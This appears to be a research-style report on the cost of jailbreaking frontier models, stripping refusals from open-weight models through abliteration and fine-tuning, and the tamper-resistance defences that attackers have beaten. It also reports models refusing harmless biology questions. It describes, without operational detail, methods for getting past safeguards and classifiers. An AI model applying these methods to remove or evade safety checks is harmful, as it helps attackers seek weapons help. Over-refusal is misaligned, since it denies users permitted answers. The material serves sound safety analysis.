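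The expert's 385 successes against Grok 4.5 mean that more than three quarters of the hand-built attacks worked as universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. None worked that way against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result isn't limited to one release.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower prices than the table, at $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calculated the $58 average by dividing its spending on random attacks by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies it spent about $3,650.

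An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 slight variations on one idea are less useful than 63 different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is the one in the table. It is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

with a correction for near-duplicates. They imagine an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to make sure it is reliable. Someone who skipped the quick check would pay much more, $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5. All these prices are low, and the ranking of the models stayed the same whatever settings the team chose.

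The $14,200 figure is a minimum cost that FAR.AI calculated from failed attacks, not the price of a jailbreak that anyone found. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work, and FAR.AI converted a limit of this sort into a minimum cost. The figure depends largely on how long FAR.AI searched, which is why Grok 4.5 has the same figure in biology as Fable 5 has in every area. For the same reason, it can't be used to rank the safety of the models that passed, since the true cost of a jailbreak could be $15,000 or many times that.

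The leaderboard's figure is also the cost of finding a jailbreak by random search through these 67 techniques. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses because they were too expensive to run at this scale, even though they tend to work best against strong defences. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in weeks. The leaderboard therefore shows that two companies have blocked the easy attacks and two others haven't.

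Timm and colleagues list other limits. Their costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. They tested ordinary conversations, not agents that act over many steps. They checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help anyone build a weapon.

The graders also made mistakes. When people labelled 600 of the responses by hand, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If the graders always missed a third of the successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Their miss rate can't always be that high, since the same method found 10 universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the finding that none of the four flagship models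 had a universal jailbreak in biology is less certain than the jailbreaks found in other domains.

### Why biology is better protected

Even so, biology is much better protected than everything else, which fits what Davies found. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for chemical weapons cost about $100, while 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The company can evidently build stronger safeguards than it has built for chemistry.

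According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks this is partly because developers' voluntary commitments concentrated on biology, and good safeguards take about a year of testing and repair. Biology also has a clearer boundary between harmless and dangerous questions. For chemical weapons, international treaties already name the main agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry.

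A developer can also be overcautious in biology without losing much business. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and routed it to a weaker model. That is irritating, but few customers pay for a model to answer questions like that. Many pay for it to write software, and the code for a malicious program that hides deep in an operating system looks a lot like the code for a legitimate driver. An equally cautious safeguard in cybersecurity would block much of what the company sells.

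For most of a decade, Gleave believed that nobody would solve this kind of problem. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful request over a long conversation, because an attack succeeds only if the model understands the request and keeps helping for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He remains pessimistic about requests whose answers have both good and bad uses.

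### Models that don't need a jailbreak

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if a model answers harmful questions when asked directly. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests whether models do this with BioTIER, a set of 542 questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). A model should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for a member of the public, of which 249 are on the most dangerous topics and 149 are on research with both good and harmful uses. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some are close to the boundary.

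SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from 10 developers. Refusal rates on dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of them, with its safeguards still in place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score as only 64.6%, but that ranked second among 13 models.

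SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It bases this on these results and on an estimate that open-weight models are only about four months behind. Critics make the same argument, but SecureBio builds tests of safeguards. BioTIER supports the claim that permissive open-weight models are available, but it doesn't grade the quality of answers, and many of the models that rarely refused were old or small.

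Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google added or tightened a classifier. Grok 4.7's fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions, but on October 29, 2026 it answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of them, while its refusals of dangerous questions hardly changed. These results are compatible with Anthropic's tiny refusal rate on ordinary traffic, because most people, unlike biologists, never ask questions that resemble dangerous ones.

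A high refusal rate can depend on a single layer of defence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task that asks an AI agent to get around the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Every version of the model with full safeguards refused every request. But when OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, so anyone who had jailbroken the classifiers would have met almost no further resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

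### Does ten hours of work stop anyone?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. People discussing its third version have disagreed about whether jailbreak resistance slows a serious attacker at all.

One critic thinks that an attacker can jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of work. That is a minor inconvenience compared with building a biological weapon, which would take vastly longer. The critic considers it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking will remain at most a moderate obstacle.

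Defenders replied that the critic's example concerned a chemical weapon. The Anthropic safeguards covered only biology at the time, so the example showed little about how well they worked. The people who had publicised the example acknowledged missing this restriction. They had since found a way past the biology filters too. It took about 40 person-hours and worked in a range of settings. They reported it and Anthropic fixed it, but they didn't know how many similar weaknesses remained.

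Forty hours is one working week, which hardly matters if a project takes a year, so the critic's argument about time still holds after the correction. But the forty hours were worked by people who jailbreak models professionally. Someone with the biological skills for such a project may not have this skill, or know anybody trustworthy who does. Jailbreak resistance then works less as a delay than as a requirement for another specialist. It will do little against a state or a large organisation, which can recruit one.

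Detection could matter more than time, because an attacker usually has to send many failed requests before finding a jailbreak, and each gives the developer a chance to notice. But resellers limit how much bans help. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says that everyone he knows in China has a Claude account through resellers, although Anthropic doesn't allow accounts there. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, so that an attacker would lose money with every banned account.

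Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a developer can usually fix a jailbreak it learns of. They complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find. Attackers won't report theirs, so developers can fix those only if monitoring detects them.

Another reply is that an attacker may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbroken model could produce a convincing recipe that fails, or several recipes that contradict each other. Some jailbreaks do make models less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. Defenders can't count on this any longer, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found losses below 5% with the strongest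 attack. The attacker's inability to check answers is a more lasting obstacle, but it applies just as much to answers from an open-weight model, and probably more if that model is weaker.

One of the defenders also conceded that the focus on universal jailbreaks can mislead. A group with its own jailbreaker can make a new jailbreak for each of the few questions it can't answer by other means, so it doesn't need one that works on every question. A model with no known universal jailbreak may still give such a group what it needs, as long as the extra attempts don't expose the group.

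### Switching to another closed model

Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try another service instead of downloading a model. FAR.AI expects such a person to try several, so it argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models available. Marshall and colleagues call this behavior "safeguard arbitrage", and worry that people could also combine answers from several models to get information that no single model would provide.

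In the earlier invented example, 60 people switched to a weaker stripped model because of better safeguards, which prevented 1.8 successful attacks. A poorly guarded closed model may suit them better than the stripped one, because it can be more capable and needs no special hardware. If they could easily jailbreak another company's model and had a 4% chance of success with it, compared with 5% using the original model, the safeguards would prevent only 0.6 successful attacks.

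The leaderboard suggests that this was the situation in July 2026 for chemical weapons, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. There was still a gap in Gray Swan's November tests. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, about four times the 1.4% rate with GPT-6.2 Astra. In biology the difference was about twofold.

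A closed model with weak safeguards is easier to fix than an open-weight model stripped of them, because its developer can still improve them. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks found 10 universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. FAR.AI says the defences that would close the remaining gaps are public and that competitors already use them. But Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that if every American developer adopted these defences, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

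## How cheaply safeguards can be removed

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had removed most of the refusals from GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models, for about $4,400. Three years earlier, researchers had done the same to a much smaller model for less than $200. Someone seriously planning a biological weapon or a large cyberattack could probably afford either sum, so the evidence is strong for the critics' claim that safeguards can be removed cheaply. But the cost of removing refusals doesn't show how much help the model can then give.

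### Why a little training is enough

Refusal training uses far less data than pretraining and mostly changes whether a model will provide information it learned in pretraining. Reversing it takes much less time than teaching a model that information, because the expensive pretraining doesn't have to be repeated.

Experiments with harmless data support this explanation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's refusals. Those examples can't have taught the model anything about weapons, so the training only had to disturb its tendency to refuse.

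A later paper by Qi and others, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), suggests why this tendency is so easy to disturb. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, where a model starts either to refuse or to help. Once it has started to help, little in its training makes it stop.

The low prices therefore don't show that all harmful fine-tuning is cheap. Some of it aims to add a skill the model lacks, which is much more like ordinary training and takes good examples, someone who can judge them, and possibly a lot of computing power. Removing refusals takes none of this because the knowledge is already in the model. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), that knowledge remains even in models with special protection against fine-tuning, and simpler attacks can extract it.

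### The price from Llama 2 to GLM-5.3

Two papers from October 2023 are still the usual references for how little it costs to remove safeguards. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

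Other teams soon had similar results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* mentions one team that removed the safeguards from a smaller Llama 2 model and another that needed only about a hundred examples.

All of these models are now obsolete. Newer models are larger, and developers have spent a lot more on safety training, so their safeguards could be harder to remove. The best test of whether they are is Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. It has 753 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, more than ten times as many as the largest Llama 2.

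*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours, at a cost of roughly $4,400, to abliterate GLM-5.3. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that run AI models. Anthropic estimated that a team with practice would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before abliteration and between 2% and 12% afterwards.

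The cost of removing safeguards has risen roughly in line with model size. Lermen and colleagues paid at most about $3 per billion parameters. Anthropic paid about $6, and its estimate for a practised team works out at $1.60. The comparison is loose because one team fine-tuned its model, the other abliterated it, and computing prices have changed since. Still, three years of work on safeguards don't seem to have made removal much more expensive for a model of a given size.

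If the price per parameter stayed in the same range, removing the safeguards from the larger, 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model that Hadley discusses would cost about $4,500 to $16,000. This is an extrapolation, and a model that large could bring new difficulties. But the price would have to be many times higher to stop a well-funded group.

Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. In 2025 tests, Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit could not strip the safeguards from the largest Llama 3 model, whose 405 billion parameters were too many for their eight-GPU machine. They had to write separate software to fine-tune a compressed version, and they couldn't abliterate it at all. The gap between Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours and its estimate of 600 also suggests that much of the compute goes into working out the method. A group without a good machine-learning engineer might fail, although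 it could wait for somebody else to publish the result.

### How far to trust the GLM-5.3 result

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it benefits if people think a cheap open-weight rival is dangerous. Vonk makes this point but accepts the findings, which are also consistent with what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote in July about the previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

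Hadley complained about the lack of public tests, but a competitor has now supplied them for GLM-5.3. Z.AI held back the model's weights for two weeks after the August 14 launch to finish its safety tests and strengthen the safeguards. According to Vonk, modified versions were online within days of the weights' release.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated cyberattacks. Abliteration worked every time, and two methods that left the weights alone worked 64% and 92% of the time. Anthropic reports that these attacks did not succeed against its Claude models with their safeguards on. But two of the three, including abliteration, are impossible through Claude's API because they need more control over the model than a customer has. Only the remaining attack, which worked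 64% of the time on GLM-5.3, tests how well the two companies trained their models to refuse. The other results show the advantage of keeping the weights private.

For some requests, an attacker doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's original safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The model also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. Estimates of the cost of removing safeguards can therefore overstate what an attacker has to spend.

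### Stripping compared with jailbreaking

In July 2026, FAR.AI's leaderboard listed the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak outside biology as $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. Stripping GLM-5.3 therefore costs more than jailbreaking a poorly defended closed model and less than jailbreaking a well-defended one. The jailbreak estimates cover only queries and the stripping estimates only computing time, so neither includes the wages of the experts who built the tools. A stripped model also lasts longer than a jailbreak, because an attacker has to pay for a new jailbreak whenever the developer blocks the old one.

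Running a large model costs money too. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Storing each of its parameters in one byte takes about 750 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker might rent 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic's figures imply, the rent would be $32 an hour, or $1,280 for a 40-hour week. That is more than a practised team would spend on stripping the model's safeguards, and the rent grows with the length of the project. Both costs are small compared with the cost of laboratory equipment.

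### Willingness and ability

Most figures for stripped models measure how often they comply. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, for example, the abliterated model's score of 100% means that it complied in every run, not that every attack would have worked against a real target. Finding out whether a stripped model is as capable as the original requires a separate test.

| Model and method | Willingness | Ability afterwards |
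|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Usually complied with under 5% of dangerous requests before, and with up to 95% after | Knowledge about the same; ordinary answers typically 10–30 points worse |
| Llama 3, abliterated (Dombrowski and colleagues) | As above | Knowledge about the same; ordinary answers about as good |
| GLM-5.3, abliterated (Fasano and colleagues) | Refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before, and 2–12% after | No drop on science questions |

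How much fine-tuning appears to damage Llama 3 models depends on the test. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples hardly changed their accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions. But when the researchers asked 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the written answers, the fine-tuned models did noticeably worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Abliteration caused hardly any loss on either test, so an attacker has little reason to accept the damage from fine-tuning.

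GLM-5.3's unchanged science results are therefore reassuring to an attacker, but they don't prove that the model lost no ability, because short questions can miss damage that matters in long tasks. Suppose abliteration lowered a model's chance of getting each step of an attack right from 99% to 98%. Nobody would notice the difference on a test of single steps. But over 50 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the chance of finishing would fall from about 61% to 36%. Nothing in these results suggests that abliteration does this, but trivia or science questions couldn't rule it out.

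Stripping an open-weight model's safeguards has an advantage over jailbreaks that make a model much less capable. The attacker can expect to keep nearly all of the model's ability from the start, without having to find an unusually good jailbreak.

### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues scored models by multiplying compliance by accuracy. Most of the original Llama 3 models scored below 0.05, regardless of size. The larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that complied unusually often with its safeguards in place.

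After the researchers removed the refusals, scores rose with model size. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model (one billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest. The smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81 if both complied with 95% of dangerous requests.

These scores understate the difference, because every question has four possible answers and random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, an accuracy of 55% means that it can answer 40% of the questions without guessing, and 85% means 80%. On this rough correction, the largest model can answer twice as many questions as the smallest.

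A developer who tests its models only with their refusals in place would almost entirely miss this danger, because the models would appear about equally safe at every size even as the stripped copies became steadily more useful to an attacker. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for weapons-related dangers after trying to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 is the kind of test they wanted, but it came more than six weeks after Z.AI launched the model.

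The study covers only two families of models, both with fairly simple safeguards, and the trend may not hold for every later model.

### The supply of stripped models

Most people who want a stripped model can download one that someone else has made. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. By November, people had also uploaded stripped versions of GLM-5.3. The uploader of one says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic measured for its own stripped copy.

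Even an exact count of stripped models would be a poor measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one good copy of one capable model. The 6,500 tagged models are about 0.2% of the site's public model repositories, which *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) put at 3,273,389 in November. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so some may exaggerate and others may not tag a stripped model at all. Many of the 6,500 are probably small models or near-copies of each other.

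Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. The rules don't make clear whether a model with its refusals removed counts as designed for any of these. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that their creators promote for cyberattacks, including one whose creators say it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the others.

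A stricter policy might still do some good. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that distributing stripped models to everyone is a different matter. The first person to strip a large model needs skill and perhaps a few thousand dollars, while everyone else can download the result for free. Removing the popular copies would mainly hinder people who couldn't strip a model themselves. It would do little against skilled groups or people who already had a copy.

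Stripped models also have legitimate uses. Security teams need to imitate attackers, and FAR.AI wrote many of its own test requests with a jailbroken open-weight model. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". That is accurate about the model's willingness to answer, but the harm it can do also depends on the knowledge it contains, so a stripped GLM-5.3 is more concerning than a stripped Llama 2.

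Users also do not need a data centre to use a stripped model. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (famesystems, 2026) reports that by September 8, 2026, less than four weeks after GLM-5.3's launch, a startup was selling access to a version it had stripped of its safeguards. The company advertises it for offensive cyber operations and for testing AI agents, and keeps the modified weights on its own servers. Customers avoid the cost of hardware but give up the privacy of running their own copy. That loss of privacy might deter a careful terrorist more than an impatient criminal.

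People who download models from strangers also risk running malicious code. Düzgün scanned every public repository on Hugging Face, more than three million in all, and found five that carried such code, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a program that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. Five repositories are too few to deter many users, whether or not they mean harm.

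### Fine-tuning a closed model

Attackers can sometimes remove a closed model's refusals without stealing its weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then uses that copy through the API. Businesses use this to teach a model their house style or product details. Qi and colleagues used such a service for their experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

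Companies responded by screening the training data that customers upload. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the screening worked in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a study led from FAR.AI. They attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, including five OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, three versions of Gemini, and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google's service did not.

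The checks failed. Training jobs cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The researchers then sent the models 60 harmful requests in six categories and scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). The most effective method, which trained a model to be especially vulnerable to a particular jailbreak, consistently scored near 1. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was much less effective on some models, scoring about 0.35 on GPT-4o. In several cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

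Murphy and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models on broad academic knowledge. Three did about as well after the attack as before, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse. The scores for harmful answers need more caution, because the automated grader judged whether answers were specific and convincing, not whether they were correct. A high score therefore shows that a model was willing to give detailed answers, not that they would help anyone build a weapon.

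Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model people can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will do anything it is asked. This is a fair description of publishing weights but is less accurate for a fine-tuning service, where the developer can inspect the training data, keeps the resulting model, and can delete it. The customer can't post that model on Hugging Face, so each new attacker has to get past the developer's checks again.

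A developer can also keep running its classifiers on a fine-tuned copy's answers. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the classifiers made up for an early version's very weak refusals on one biology task, which suggests they could do the same for a fine-tuned copy. SecureBio had not fine-tuned the model to evade the classifiers, as a real attacker might. Still, the result shows that someone who trains away a closed model's refusals may have removed only one of several safeguards.

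These advantages depend on the developer using them. Google could have screened training data in 2025 but didn't. OpenAI and Amazon did screen it, but they didn't stop the attack. Murphy and colleagues point out that a screening system has to catch every method of evasion, because an attacker needs only one that works.

The simplest protection is not to offer fine-tuning on the most capable models. The Anthropic model in the study was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest in a family from early 2024, so an attacker who fine-tuned it got a compliant assistant with modest abilities. The 2025 results do not show whether a customer could do the same to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. That depends on whether their developers sell fine-tuning for these models, who can buy it, and how they check the training data and the answers.

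Murphy and colleagues recommend that companies test what a model can do with no safeguards before offering it for fine-tuning, and offer it only if they can show that even then the model couldn't help cause severe harm. A developer that finds its model too dangerous can withhold fine-tuning and still sell access to the model. A developer of open-weight models has to make that judgement before it publishes the weights.

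## Whether safeguards can survive in public weights

Stripping a model of its safeguards is cheap today, but it might not stay cheap if developers found safeguards that survive changes to the weights. Attempts to make refusals hard to remove have mostly failed once outsiders tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model doesn't learn it, has worked better. But on the small models tested so far, an attacker with suitable data could add the knowledge for less than $100.

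### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can prepare a model for tampering by simulating the attack before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known way of doing this, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning (further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has). The developer then repeats three steps hundreds of times:

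1. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would regain less, while disturbing its ordinary abilities as little as possible.

The aim is to find the weights that minimise

a × (average danger after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness. Without the second term, the developer could get a perfect result by filling the model with random numbers, which would resist every attack and be useless.

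How well a safeguard resists removal depends heavily on how the developer measures danger during training. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to maximise the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by training the model to keep its predictions about dangerous text as uncertain as possible.

The test of TAR used a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about non-hazardous knowledge closely related to weapons knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

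| Subject | Score with no defence | Score with TAR, before attack | Score with TAR, average after up to 26 attacks | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

With the best of the other methods tested, the biology score climbed back to 61.3%. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

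### What happened when other people tested TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers at Princeton and Google reran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology version. Fine-tuning results vary by chance, so they repeated each attack five times. The best run of each attack scored more than 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can keep the best model and discard the rest, so the average across runs understates the risk.

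Fine-tuning the model on biology text unrelated to weapons also brought back most of the missing knowledge. That text couldn't have taught the model the answers, so TAR must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. The protection seemed to come largely from unstable training in the first few steps of an attack, the weakness Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid. RepNoise, another defence the researchers examined, failed in similar ways.

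The researchers recommend that developers describe their safeguards as narrowly as safe makers describe their safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *TamperBench* (2026) is a step towards a common test of this kind. For each attack on each of 21 open-weight models, it searches for the settings that make the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test by more than 10%. A defence is then less likely to look good just because the attack was badly configured.

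### Attacks that need no training

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) proposes a different defence, SEAM, which is meant to make a model bad at everything if an attacker fine-tunes it for harm. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in whatever direction improves its answers to the training examples. SEAM sets the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse.

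However, attackers don't have to fine-tune. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported tests of abliteration and another simple method on models protected by TAR or SEAM. Before the attacks, compliance with harmful requests was mostly below 10%. Afterwards, it ranged from 16% to 96%, depending on the model, defence and set of requests.

The top of that range somewhat overstates the attacker's success. The researchers made up to 96 abliterated versions of a model and counted a request as a success if any version complied. When they picked one version in advance, success ranged from 8% to 84% against SEAM and from 6% to 40% against TAR. But an attacker can easily keep several versions, and ten well-chosen ones achieved, on average, about 85% of the full set's success rate.

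TAR resisted attacks better than SEAM but did far more damage to the model. The model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 68% to about 47% before anyone attacked it. A developer competing for users is unlikely to publish a model in that state.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found the same weakness in three other small models. One had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had safety built into its pretraining. Methods that left the weights unchanged still made harmful answers much more common.

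Developers can add abliteration to the attacks they simulate. In the May 2026 study, this cut the success rate of abliteration on an eight-billion-parameter model from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning worked as well as before. Combining the new training with TAR gave some protection against both attacks: abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. That is progress, but a model that still complies with 43% of harmful requests does little to stop an attacker. Developers also have to choose which attacks to simulate before release, while attackers can invent new ones afterwards.

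### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

Their filter first checked each document for terms from a list they had compiled using 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

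The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder form of the biology test, which didn't show the possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (fragments) of biothreat-related text, making 10,000 small adjustments to the weights. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, the test that TAR failed, didn't bring the knowledge back.

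The models were small, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it could answer about half the biology questions. But the filtered and unfiltered models differed mainly in their training data, so the comparison is unusually clean.

Filtering training data seems to work for withholding facts from a model, but much less well for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question, but can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without any specific knowledge. A developer who filters data would therefore still want refusal training.

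### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data.

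Restoring the knowledge would cost more for a larger model. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about $5,500 for a model the size of GLM-5.3, slightly more than Anthropic paid to abliterate GLM-5.3 itself. This extrapolation is crude, because larger models may need fewer examples to learn the same thing, or may have more to relearn.

Finding the data may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the hazardous-biology documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. But that sum also paid for thousands of test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Nobody has measured how good the data has to be.

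Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and found that this hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored what the models had lost. This cost only $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters, though it took three to six times as much computation as restoring a model about a fifth of the size.

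In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) doubt that filtering caused the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. Many different sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues converted the strictly filtered model into an equivalent that learns faster, then trained it on hazardous-biology questions. After 293 steps it scored 69.3%, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data.

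Their result shows that a count of training steps can be misleading, because an attacker may be able to change it with little effort. Filtering may still have some effect. On questions held back from training, the converted model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, though with only three runs of each, this gap could be chance.

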